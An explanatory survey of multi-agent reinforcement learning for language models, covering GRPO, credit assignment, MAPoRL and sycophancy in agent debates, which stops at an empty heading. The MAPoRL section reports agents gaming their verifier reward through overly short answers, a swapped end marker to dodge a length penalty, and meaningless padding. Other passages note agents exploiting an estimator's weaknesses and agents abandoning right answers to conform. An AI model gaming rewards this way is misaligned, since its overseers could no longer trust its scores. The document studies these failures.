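# Training several language models together with reinforcement learning

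## What it means to train several language models together

In joint training, two or more language models, or one model in two or more roles, work on a task together and learn from the result. The method draws on reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each of a model's outputs a number called the reward. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Joint training also draws on multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide a task and read each other's text. Since 2024, researchers have trained debaters, critics, planners and solvers this way. Most experiments use small open models on mathematics, code and search, where a program can check the result. The findings may not carry over to larger models or to work that no program can score.

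Much of this research tests whether a jointly trained team does better than a single-agent baseline, meaning one model trained alone on the same task. Some of it also examines how the training changes the team's members, including how each one behaves afterwards on its own or with other partners.

### An episode with two roles

Suppose a language model, the generator, has to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. It writes a solution that ends in 4. A second model, the critic, reads the question and the solution and replies that the remainders of the powers of 7 repeat in a cycle of four, so 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1. The generator uses this comment to revise its solution and answers 1. A program compares this answer with the key and, because they match, gives both models a reward of 1. If the final answer had been wrong, both would have received 0.

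Each of the two models is an agent, meaning a language model that fills one position in a group and has its own prompt and inputs. Their roles are generator and critic, and the workflow is the fixed order in which the roles write and see each other's text. A rollout, or episode, is one complete run on a problem. The group reward is the score on the final output, which is given to every role. Joint training means updating two or more roles from episodes in which they act together.

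Most multi-agent systems do not train their models together. A developer writes a prompt for each role, connects the roles, and leaves the models' weights unchanged. Better prompts may improve the team, but the models don't learn from its failures.

A researcher might go a step further and train one model against a frozen partner, for example by training the critic on the episodes above while the generator's weights stay fixed. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), which presents a software framework for training whole workflows, notes that training often updates only a single model or role and leaves the wider pattern of interaction unchanged. A frozen generator keeps the critic's task stable because the drafts contain the same typical mistakes throughout training. In joint training, the drafts change while the critic learns, so a critic that has become good at catching arithmetic slips may find few of them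 left a thousand updates later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents that learn independently in such a shifting environment are not guaranteed to converge.

Supervised fine-tuning on group transcripts takes recorded conversations, usually those that ended in a right answer, and trains the models to make the recorded text more probable. Because the examples are fixed, they don't include the new behaviour of a model's partners as training changes them. Mistaken comments in a transcript that ended well stay in the training data, and failed conversations that a filter removes have no influence. The distinctions between these methods are not always clear. MALT, a 2024 system by Motwani and colleagues, labels each role's outputs by sampling many continuations from them, then trains the roles on those labels offline.

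### From policy gradients to GRPO

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, called the policy in reinforcement learning. A policy-gradient method samples an answer from the model, scores it, and adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of a high-scoring answer become more probable in the same context. The method needs only samples and scores, not an explanation of why an answer received its score.

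Raw scores are a poor guide to the size of the update. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training would push up the probability of every right answer but never push down the probability of a wrong one. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected score. The difference is called the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of what the model wrote, and a negative one lowers it. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

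Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. It also clips the update once an output's probability has moved too far from what it was when the output was sampled.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of those answers serves as the baseline. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used GRPO to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero. For R1-Zero they sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded correctness and the required format. The advantage of an answer with reward R is

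A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. The clipping from PPO remains, as does a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

If a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its formula. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token of the two successful answers more likely and every token of the two failures less likely, weighting all tokens in an answer by the same advantage A. The model would learn nothing from a group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 1, because no reward would differ from the mean.

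As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 if it is the only correct one in 16, but 1 if eight of the 16 are correct. Some later methods leave out the division.

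### GRPO for a team

The simplest way to extend GRPO to several roles is to run the whole workflow several times on one problem, compute one advantage for each run, and apply it to everything the roles wrote in that run. Multi-Agent GRPO, or MAGRPO, by Liu and colleagues, is close to this. It subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the four rewards above would give +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. It also omits the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it omits clipping because each update uses fresh samples. In a multi-turn episode, the score for a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards. Each agent has its own weights, and after training it acts only on its own inputs.

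In Liu and colleagues' coding experiment, one Qwen2.5-Coder-3B model writes a helper function and another writes the main function, without seeing each other's text. The reward builds up in levels, starting with whether both functions exist and then whether the Python is valid. It then increases with each unit test the code passes, with a bonus if the main function properly uses the helper. For comparison, they trained a single 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

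Whether the trained pair beats a single trained model depends on the problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the pair scored 61.6 percent and the single model 65.6. The pair scored higher, 71.2 percent against 66.7, on a second set that Liu and colleagues assembled from problems that divide naturally into two functions. A version in which the agents revise their code after reading error reports scored 68.4 percent on HumanEval and 75.0 on the second set, but the single model had no such reports. Joint training clearly improved on prompting, since untrained 3-billion-parameter pairs that exchanged one round of comments scored 41.2 percent on HumanEval and 41.9 on the second set, well below even the untrained single model.

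Their writing experiment is harder to interpret. Two Qwen3-1.7B agents wrote a short and a long summary of the same post, and training raised their combined score to 94.5 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for an untrained 4-billion-parameter model. But the score measures the lengths of the two summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words, and none of the baselines were trained on it. A single model trained on the same score might have closed most of the gap. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) is a peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in the AAAI conference proceedings.

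### What the group reward leaves out

Giving the generator and the critic the same advantage for each run treats their good and bad contributions alike. Four invented episodes on the remainder problem, whose answer is 1, illustrate this, with advantages computed using the GRPO formula.

| Draft | Critique | Final answer | Reward | Advantage for both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (wrong) | Correct: the cycle has length four | 1 | 1 | +1 |
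| 1 (right) | Wrong: the cycle has length five | 1, the generator ignores the critique | 1 | +1 |
| 4 (wrong) | Correct: the cycle has length four | 3, the generator slips while revising | 0 | −1 |
| 1 (right) | Wrong: the cycle has length five | 2, the generator follows the critique | 0 | −1 |

The update reinforces a false statement about the cycle because the generator happened to ignore it, and discourages a true one because the generator then made a mistake. Over these four episodes, the net effect of training is not to make the critic any more likely to write correct critiques.

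The errors cancel over many episodes if correct critiques lead to success more often than wrong ones, but this can take a long time. If the team succeeds in 60 percent of episodes with a correct critique and 50 percent of those with a wrong one, it takes roughly 200 episodes of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors above zero. If the generator never acts on the critiques, their quality doesn't affect the reward, and the critic learns from noise.

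Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each role's output contributed to the group reward. Kapoor traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. The problem became severe in cooperative multi-agent learning for games and robotics. Kapoor cites Lowe and colleagues, who showed that in a simple setting where each agent chooses at random between two actions, the chance that a single sampled episode moves the policies in the right direction shrinks in proportion to 0.5^N, where N is the number of agents. The multi-agent literature also described the lazy agent problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and another stops exploring. In teams of language models, this is a form of role collapse.

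In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the missing credit. They define the worth of a message as the average reward after that message minus the average reward from the same point over all the messages the role might have written. When agents communicate only through recorded text, a program can estimate this directly. It returns to the point where the critic was about to write, samples several critiques, runs the rest of the workflow to the end from each one, and compares the rewards. This method would compare the false claim about the cycle with other critiques of the same draft.

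Chen and colleagues trained a planner and a solver, both starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, once with this method and once with MAGRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the team trained with credit for individual messages scored 82.8 percent and the MAGRPO team 74.5 percent, averaged over five training runs. On the easier school problems of GSM8K, both scored 93.4 percent. In a separate run with longer answers, MAGRPO became unstable late in training, and the responses grew until they hit the length limit. The comparison suggests that the group reward wastes information even in a team of two, but Chen and colleagues also developed the winning method, and the main result comes from one small model with answers capped at 512 tokens.

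More precise credit also has limits. Chen and colleagues split the continuations from the opening message into two halves and checked whether the alternative messages ranked in the same order in both. The rank agreement was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The ten-agent chain opened with a reader whose message hardly affected the final reward, so there was almost nothing to credit. Zhang (2026) argues informally in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that when one score is spread over a longer run, the signal for any single decision becomes harder to tell from noise.

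A smaller experiment in *COSAC* (2026) suggests that the benefit of giving each agent separate credit also depends on the reward. Four Qwen3-0.6B agents answered science questions in turn. When the reward required them to agree on the right answer, separate credit led to a final team reward of 0.910, compared with 0.838 for a MAGRPO-style group score. When the reward counted individual correctness, the group score did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment used only ten questions, so these results are mainly illustrative.

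### Shared and separate policies

Different roles can share one model or use separate ones. Under a shared policy, every role uses the same trained weights, and only the prompts and inputs differ. Under separate policies, each role has its own trained weights. *UnityMAS-O* treats this choice as independent of the workflow and adds partial sharing, in which related roles use one model and the remaining roles use another.

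If the generator and the critic are separate policies, each one's weights are updated only through the text it wrote. If they share a policy, both texts change the same weights, so an update meant to shorten the critiques may also shorten the solutions. A shared policy needs less memory and computation and lets each role benefit from what the other has learned, but it leaves less room to specialize. Experiments are needed to determine which option gives better results.

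Under either arrangement, someone has to decide which agents' rewards to include in the mean and standard deviation. Dr. MAS, for example, computes them separately for each agent, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains.

### How the roles' rewards relate

When every role receives the same reward, the designer does not have to decide in advance what a good critique or a good plan looks like. Liu and colleagues prefer a shared reward for this reason, and they support the choice with a small game. Two agents each choose action A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if they choose differently, and nothing if both choose B. Under a shared reward, the best outcome is for both to choose A.

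The earnings can instead be split into individual rewards. In one split, each agent gets 5 when both choose A, but when they differ, the one that chose B gets 6 and the other gets 1. An agent whose partner chooses A does better with B, earning 6 instead of 5. An agent whose partner chooses B does better with A, earning 1 instead of 0. The stable outcomes are therefore those in which the agents differ, and the team earns 7 instead of 10. If the agent that chose B got 4 and the other got 3, the best outcome would remain stable. Individual rewards can supply the credit that a group reward lacks, but a badly chosen split gives agents a reason to act against the team's goal.

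Rewards can also be partly individual, as when the generator is rewarded for the final answer and the critic for judging the draft correctly. They can be opposed, as in a debate where a judge picks one winner. Among the papers in his survey whose reward he could classify, Zhang counted 15 that combine several kinds of reward and 10 that use one shared reward. He selected the papers by hand, so the counts give only a rough idea of how common each kind is.

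The experiments in the following sections divide as follows.

| Relation between the rewards | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Same reward for every role | A planner with a solver; Dr. MAS; the comparison of 36 trained workflows |
| Partly individual rewards | MAPoRL, where models discuss a problem; AT-GRPO, where roles act over several turns; a critic trained with the model it criticizes; WaltzRL, where one model comments on the safety of another's answers |
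| Opposed rewards | Debaters before a judge; models trained to compete |
| Reward for the directing model, with frozen sub-agents | Kimi K2.5 |
| Different rewards in different experiments | Agents that give way to each other; models that become alike |

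## MAPoRL: models trained to solve problems by discussion

MAPoRL is a method for training language models to improve each other's answers through discussion. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) developed it in *MAPoRL2* because they doubted that a model could learn to collaborate from recorded discussions or from practice with an unchanging partner. Each agent attempts the whole problem, reads the other agents' attempts and tries again, rather than taking a separate role such as planner or solver. The peer-reviewed version, *MAPoRL* (2025), appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

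### The discussion and its reward

In the first turn, each agent answers the question alone. In every later turn, it sees the question and all the answers so far, including its own, and writes a new answer. A majority vote among the last turn's answers decides the result.

Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 from a verifier, a language model that reads a full or partial solution and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. To train it for mathematics, Park and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,463 GSM8K questions and kept 20 right and 20 wrong ones per question. When the model produced too few right or wrong solutions, they generated more, for instance by showing it a correct solution or steering it into a trivial error. They gave every partial solution the same label, right or wrong, as the full solution it came from.

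The reward for an answer depends on its own score and on the scores of the answers that follow. If V(t, a) is the verifier's score for agent a in turn t, the reward is

reward(t, a) = [V(t, a) + Σ γ^(k−t) · M(k)] / Σ γ^(k−t)

where M(k) is the average score of all the agents in turn k. The upper sum runs over the turns after t, and the lower sum runs over turn t and all later ones. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. Park and colleagues call this the influence-aware reward.

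Suppose two agents discuss a problem for two turns and γ is 1. Their first answers score 0.2 and 0.9. Their second answers score 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.85. The first agent earns (0.2 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.525 for its opening answer, and the second agent earns 0.875. In the last turn, each earns only its own score. This reward gives agents a reason to help each other, and giving the first agent more than 0.2 for its poor opening makes sense if that answer gave the second agent a useful idea. But the reward doesn't measure who helped, so the first agent would earn the same 0.525 if the second agent had ignored its answer.

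It is unclear how much this reward contributed to the published results. Park and colleagues also define a cumulative reward, which counts only the agent's own later answers, and they list that reward rather than the influence-aware one in their settings for all experiments.

MAPoRL trains the models with PPO, using a separate policy for each agent in each turn. These policies share a frozen base model and differ only in a set of added weights less than 0.2 percent of the base model's size. Each policy has its own value network, which predicts the reward. The reward arrives at the last token of an answer, and PPO uses the value network's predictions to spread it over the earlier tokens. A token gets a positive advantage if the predicted reward rises after it. A small penalty keeps each policy close to its starting point.

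As a simplification, the value network takes only the question and the answer in progress as input. Park and colleagues assume that the answer reflects whatever matters in the earlier discussion. When it doesn't, the network's estimate can't account for a partner having already solved the problem, and the agent may get credit for the partner's work.

### What the verifier rewards

Park and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible verifier, trained to the lowest possible loss, outputs the true probability that a final answer is correct. But this is the probability in the verifier's training data, where they made half of the solutions to each question correct and none of the solutions came from a discussion. In joint training, the verifier scores answers written in response to other answers, by agents that are being trained to get high scores from it.

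The agents soon found ways to score well without reasoning well. They wrote very short answers, so Park and colleagues penalized any answer under 50 tokens. Some agents evaded the minimum by ending their answers with a different marker. On the language task, agents padded their answers with meaningless text, so Park and colleagues added a prompt to check whether an answer contained any reasoning. They also penalized agents for repeating the same words more than three times in a row, with a penalty of 10 on a scale where the best score is 1. They report that these fixes made such cases much rarer.

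Park and colleagues compared the final votes with the answer keys, so the published accuracies do not depend on the verifier's judgment. They could have used the keys for the reward too, as Guo and colleagues did for DeepSeek-R1. They preferred a verifier because it could also score problems that have no key. Their experiments did not test that use, since they needed keys to train the verifier.

### Results on mathematics and language inference

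Most of the experiments used Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, in a compressed form and with answers of at most 300 tokens. For mathematics, the agents trained on 12,800 synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K. The other task was ANLI, a set of deliberately hard examples in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Park and colleagues trained two agents over three turns, leaving the first turn untrained, and then tested groups of three agents.

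The table shows the percentage of majority votes that were right after each turn. For agents tested on the task they trained on, each figure after the first turn is the published share of answers that stayed right plus the share that became right.

| Test set | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained on mathematics | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
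| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained on ANLI | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| ANLI | Trained on mathematics | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Discussion did little for the untrained agents and eventually made them worse, even though they could write answers twice as long. On GSM8K, much of the benefit of training came from keeping right answers. In the second turn, the untrained agents changed 10.2 percent of answers from wrong to right and 9.1 percent from right to wrong, compared with 14.3 and 2.3 percent for the trained agents. On ANLI, however, the trained agents changed slightly more answers from right to wrong in the second turn than the untrained agents did, 8.6 percent against 7.2. Optional bonuses for correcting oneself and persuading others raised accuracy only modestly.

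The training doesn't seem to have made the models better at mathematics itself. Without any discussion, the untrained model solved 60.9 percent of GSM8K problems, and the models trained for the second and third turns solved 60.4 and 61.1 percent. So the trained agents must have learned to make better use of the discussion.

In the later turns, each agent's prompt includes the verifier's scores for its own previous answer and the other agents' answers, with an explanation that a score near 1 means the answer is probably right. An agent could improve a great deal by learning to copy the answer with the highest score. Park and colleagues report that the verifier is 91 percent accurate on GSM8K, far more accurate than the agents, but they don't compare the discussion with a program that picks the highest-scored answer from the first turn.

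The verifier's stated accuracy on ANLI is 92 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the agents' final result of 53 percent. With such a verifier, one could write an argument for each of the three possible labels, keep the one with the highest score and do much better than the agents did. Either the agents made little use of the scores or the verifier was less accurate on new questions. Park and colleagues don't state which questions they used to measure its accuracy.

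One sample discussion in MAPoRL is about how many limbs a person grows in 15 days on a serum that adds an arm every three days and a leg every five days. All three agents first gave wrong answers (2, 12 and 4), and the verifier scored them below 0.17. In the next turn, all three added five arms and three legs and answered 8. Two of them had already worked out both numbers in the first turn, so seeing the others' answers may have helped. But the low scores also gave every agent a reason to try again, and a single model given the same warning might have corrected itself.

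The scores also make the transfer results harder to interpret. Agents trained on ANLI gained 4.3 points over the first turn when they discussed GSM8K problems, about a third of what agents trained on mathematics gained. Agents trained on mathematics gained 2.5 points on ANLI, or 30 of the 1,200 test questions, and Park and colleagues give no margin of error. They interpret the transfer as a general ability to collaborate, but a habit of trusting high scores would transfer just as well if a verifier for the new task supplied them.

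To compare MAPoRL with supervised fine-tuning, Park and colleagues recorded 12,800 discussions between untrained agents on GSM8K. They discarded those that ended in a wrong vote and trained a model on the 1,280 whose final answers scored highest. Its accuracy was 57.8 percent in the second turn and 52.5 percent in the third, each about 11 points below the untrained agents. Since untrained agents rarely discuss well, their successful transcripts may contain few useful corrections to imitate. Park and colleagues acknowledge that more data might have helped and cite two studies from the same period that improved groups of models through repeated rounds of fine-tuning on augmented examples.

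They also trained pairs of different models, Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3 with Llama-3-8B, in two-turn discussions. They conclude that models with different strengths can complement each other after training. However, they published the accuracies only in a plot whose axis runs from 60 to 77.5 percent. They also did not include a pair of identical models trained the same way, so training alone could account for the improvement.

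### The argument for training every partner

Park and colleagues never trained a language model alone, either on single answers or in discussion with a frozen partner. Their argument that training individual models is not enough comes from a simplified game, although the abstract presents it as an experimental finding. They also don't compare a group of three models, which writes nine answers over three turns of discussion, with a single trained model that votes over nine attempts.

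In each turn of the game, two agents choose whether to collaborate or act independently. An agent acting independently uses a conventional approach, which has a chance R_ind of giving a right answer at once. An agent that collaborates offers a partial or exploratory idea, which has a lower immediate chance of success, R_col. Enough collaboration leads to what Park and colleagues call synergy, after which each agent earns R_syn. They set R_syn to 1 to represent a practically certain solution.

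With two turns, and synergy in the second turn only if both agents collaborated in the first, an agent has to weigh an immediate loss against a possible gain. Suppose R_ind is 0.6 and R_col is 0.3. Acting independently in both turns earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Collaborating in the first turn earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 if the partner also collaborates, and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if the partner does not. Collaboration therefore pays only when

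(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

where π is the probability that the partner collaborates. Here the condition is 0.4π ≥ 0.3, so the partner must collaborate at least 75 percent of the time. Against a fixed partner that does so 70 percent of the time, collaboration earns 1.18 on average, and training would teach the agent to act independently.

Park and colleagues argue that two agents that learn together can escape this trap. The condition in their main text requires R_syn to exceed 2R_ind − R_col, which is 0.9 in the example, so the pair appears to meet it. But this condition only ensures that when both agents already collaborate, neither gains by stopping. Both acting independently is also stable, because an agent that starts to collaborate while the other does not earns 0.9 instead of 1.2.

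A stricter condition determines which outcome the pair reaches. The proof in the appendix gives both agents a bonus for choosing at random, then shrinks the bonus to zero. The agents end up collaborating if R_syn exceeds 3R_ind − 2R_col. The main text prints this term with R_ind and R_col swapped, which means it never affects the outcome. In the example, the correct term equals 1.2, which is more than the R_syn of 1, so the jointly trained pair would also learn to act independently.

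Under the stricter condition, collaboration must earn more reward than acting independently when the partner picks either option with equal probability, which is roughly how both agents behave while the bonus is large. If R_ind is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the rate at which the partner must collaborate drops from 75 to 40 percent. Two agents that start near 50 percent then reinforce each other's collaboration, while an agent with a fixed partner that collaborates 30 percent of the time still learns to act independently. So in this short game, joint training has an advantage only over training with a fixed partner that collaborates less than half the time. Training with a fixed partner that collaborates more often would work at least as well.

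Longer games provide evidence more favourable to joint training. Park and colleagues computed the best strategies for games of 10 and 20 turns, averaging over 5,000 random choices of R_ind and R_col. An agent with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaboration even when the partner collaborated 50 to 70 percent of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated much more, starting in the first turn. Park and colleagues calculated these strategies without using language models, and found those of the adapting pair by solving the game backwards from its last turn.

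Gradient-based training may fail to reach a solution that is stable in theory. *When Debate Fails* reports such a case from a different game, in which a prover presents arguments to an estimator. Even with rewards that closely followed the theory, the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

### Does discussion resemble the game?

In the game, an agent has to give up some accuracy now for a better answer later. Agents were unlikely to learn this trade-off in MAPoRL's main experiment, because it did not train the first turn, where exploratory ideas would help the other agents most. Most of the improvement appeared in the second turn, as soon as the agents read each other's answers. They seem to have gained accuracy immediately by reading a partner's solution and correcting their own, without the trade-off that the argument depends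 on.

Most of the problems also don't require two contributors. The untrained model solves about 61 percent of GSM8K alone, and if any one agent finds a good answer, the others may only need to adopt it. Park and colleagues describe the short game as needing a single collaborative action, but their formula fits the version in which both agents must collaborate. If one action were enough, the formula would reverse. With R_ind at 0.6, an agent should collaborate only if its partner does so at most 25 percent of the time, and otherwise leave the work to the partner. Joint training could then produce a lazy agent instead of two agents that collaborate.

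A frozen language model also differs from the fixed partner in the game, which collaborates at the same rate whatever the other agent does. The frozen model's weights stay the same, but it reads the discussion and can change its answer in response to a good explanation. An agent could therefore learn to give explanations that suit this particular partner. The game does not address whether those explanations would work with other partners.

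### Overfitting to one partner

Research on simulated users provides more direct evidence on this problem. Developers often train an assistant by having it talk to a second language model that plays the user. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call simulator collapse. The simulating model tends to give the same few kinds of reply, and the trained model learns narrow strategies that exploit them but work poorly with other simulators and with real people.

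Yu and colleagues tried two remedies on three benchmarks, including a task of persuading someone to donate to charity and a set of customer-service problems. One remedy, verbalized sampling, does not change the simulator's weights. The simulator generates a range of possible replies with their probabilities, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9 percent over ordinary training with a single simulator. The other remedy trains the model together with a population of simulators that also learn, and the gain rose to as much as 14 percent. A study with human participants found a similar improvement.

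These results support Park and colleagues' doubts about training with a single frozen partner, but for a different reason. In their game, training with a fixed partner fails because the partner collaborates too rarely and never adapts. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the frozen partner was too predictable, and making it more varied helped considerably. Training with a population of learning partners helped further, but that gain could come from the number of partners as well as their learning, so it does not show that training with one other learner, as MAPoRL does, would be enough.

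*LOGIGEN* (2026) also found that variety mattered when the partner stayed frozen. Its agents trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, either at a low temperature, which makes the model's wording nearly the same each time, or at a higher one. The agent trained with the repetitive user appeared to learn better when tested with that same user. But when GPT-4.1 replaced that user, this agent's performance declined, while the performance of the agent trained with the more varied user held up.

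Another way to limit the damage is to rely less on the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests starting each practice conversation with the opening of a real one and letting the simulator continue for only a few turns. The simulator's errors then have fewer turns to build up, though the assistant gets less practice at planning a long conversation.

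MAPoRL's agents could overfit in the same way. Their partners learn, but all the agents come from the same training run, and in most experiments they are copies of the same base model. Park and colleagues tested the trained agents on an unfamiliar task but not with unfamiliar partners. An agent that learned to rely on its partners' habits, or on the verifier scores beside their answers, might discuss a problem less well with a different model or a person.

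## Agents that give way to each other, and training meant to change it

In sycophantic agreement, an agent adopts another agent's answer because that agent asserted it, without a good reason to think it right. Researchers first used the word sycophancy for models that agree too readily with their users. Among agents, sycophancy undermines the main advantage of a group, because an agent with the right answer can help the others only if it keeps that answer.

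### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose five agents answer four questions, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. All five are right on the first question, three on the second, and two on each of the others. They then read each other's answers, and every agent in a minority switches to the majority's answer. The 20 answers change as follows.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
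| Right at first | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong at first | 2 | 6 |

Agreement, the share of answers that match the most common answer to the same question, rises from 70 to 100 percent, while accuracy falls from 60 to 50 percent. A majority vote gets two of the four questions right before and after, because agents that join the majority can't change which answer wins.

The table shows how many changes there were, but not why they happened. An agent may switch because a partner's argument exposed a mistake, which is a good reason to switch. Even without an argument, a count of votes can be a good reason if the partners are usually right and tend to make different mistakes. Agents can also converge without influencing each other, since copies of one model often make the same error when they think again. A unanimous vote is not evidence of giving way if the agents never exchanged messages.

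### Would the agent have changed its answer anyway?

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, checked whether agents influenced each other by having each one also answer a second time alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent answered these questions again in three separate trials: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. The agents changed 37 percent of their 5,200 answers when they answered alone. Simply comparing answers before and after discussion would have attributed many such changes to the discussion.

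Agents kept 3,277 answers when they had no partners, but they changed 29.3 percent of these to a partner's answer when they saw only the others' answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Of these changes, 295 were from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Since the agents corrected slightly more answers than they made wrong, they must sometimes have used the others' answers sensibly as evidence. Some changes were probably due to chance, because an agent that kept its answer in one solo trial might have changed it in another.

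These individual gains didn't improve the group's decision. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time whether the agents had read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone. The discussion used 57 percent more tokens.

Asking agents to give reasons does not reliably stop them from adopting each other's wrong answers. In a further test, Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from one partner, using cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64 percent of the time when it appeared alone and 87 percent of the time when it came with a plausible but false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 20 and 37 percent of the time.

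### How untrained discussions fail

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of debates in which the agents do not all end up right, counting only debates that begin with a disagreement and at least one correct agent. In the example above, the second, third and fourth questions count, and the agents do not all end up right on the third and fourth, so the rate is 67 percent. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, two copies of Llama 3.3-70B had a rate of 86 percent and three copies had 49 percent. But the rate also includes debates that end without agreement, so two agents that never changed their answers would score 100 percent.

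To measure sycophancy more directly, Yao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to rate how much each agent echoed the others. On CommonsenseQA, the rating correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. But they instructed GPT-5-mini to look for answers that had changed to match other agents', so the two measures partly record the same events. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) treats it as a sign of sycophancy when an agent writes no identifiable reasoning after a debate. In that paper's experiments, ordinary debate reduced agreement on one set of questions, raising the share with no majority answer from 0.4 to 15.2 percent.

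An agent is most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shares it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) observed this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, using groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared the accuracy of the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell for every group. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, the accuracy of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Debate helped some groups on school mathematics, where one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents improved from 88.4 to 92.8 percent. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended up right over 97 percent of the time, but models differed clearly in how well they did when the majority was wrong.

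In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) distinguish three ways debate fails. In sycophantic conformity, agents uncritically adopt the most common answer. In contextual fragility, reading other agents' reasoning disrupts an agent that had the right answer, whether or not it then agrees with anyone. In consensus collapse, the vote discards a right answer that at least one agent gave.

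In the tests, teams of ten copies of one small model either debated or revised their answers alone over three rounds. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains questions from difficult MMLU subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Agreement, debating | Agreement, alone | Team accuracy, debating | Team accuracy, alone | Right answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
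|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 83.5 | 73.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 42.3 | 55.2 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 90.1 | 81.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 79.6 | 64.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate made the Qwen teams agree more and answer less accurately than teams whose agents worked alone. The Llama result points the same way, but its difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. On GSM-Hard, however, Ministral agents abandoned 70 percent of their right answers while agreement fell, so sycophancy can't be the main explanation for their failure.

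On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they lost right ones, and Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the exchanges helped individual agents but the vote then lost the gain. But the first rate is a share of the wrong answers and the second a share of the right ones. If 60 percent of the answers were right at first, debate would correct 7.6 of every 100 answers and spoil 7.7, so there would be no gain for the vote to lose. The debating agents may instead have settled on an answer too early, since the accuracy of teams working alone tended to rise from round to round.

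Bertalanič and Fortuna measure consensus collapse by subtracting the team's accuracy from the share of questions on which at least one agent was right. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, the gap is 24.3 points. The gap overstates the collapse, because at least one of ten agents will often pick the right option out of four by luck.

### The limits of prompting

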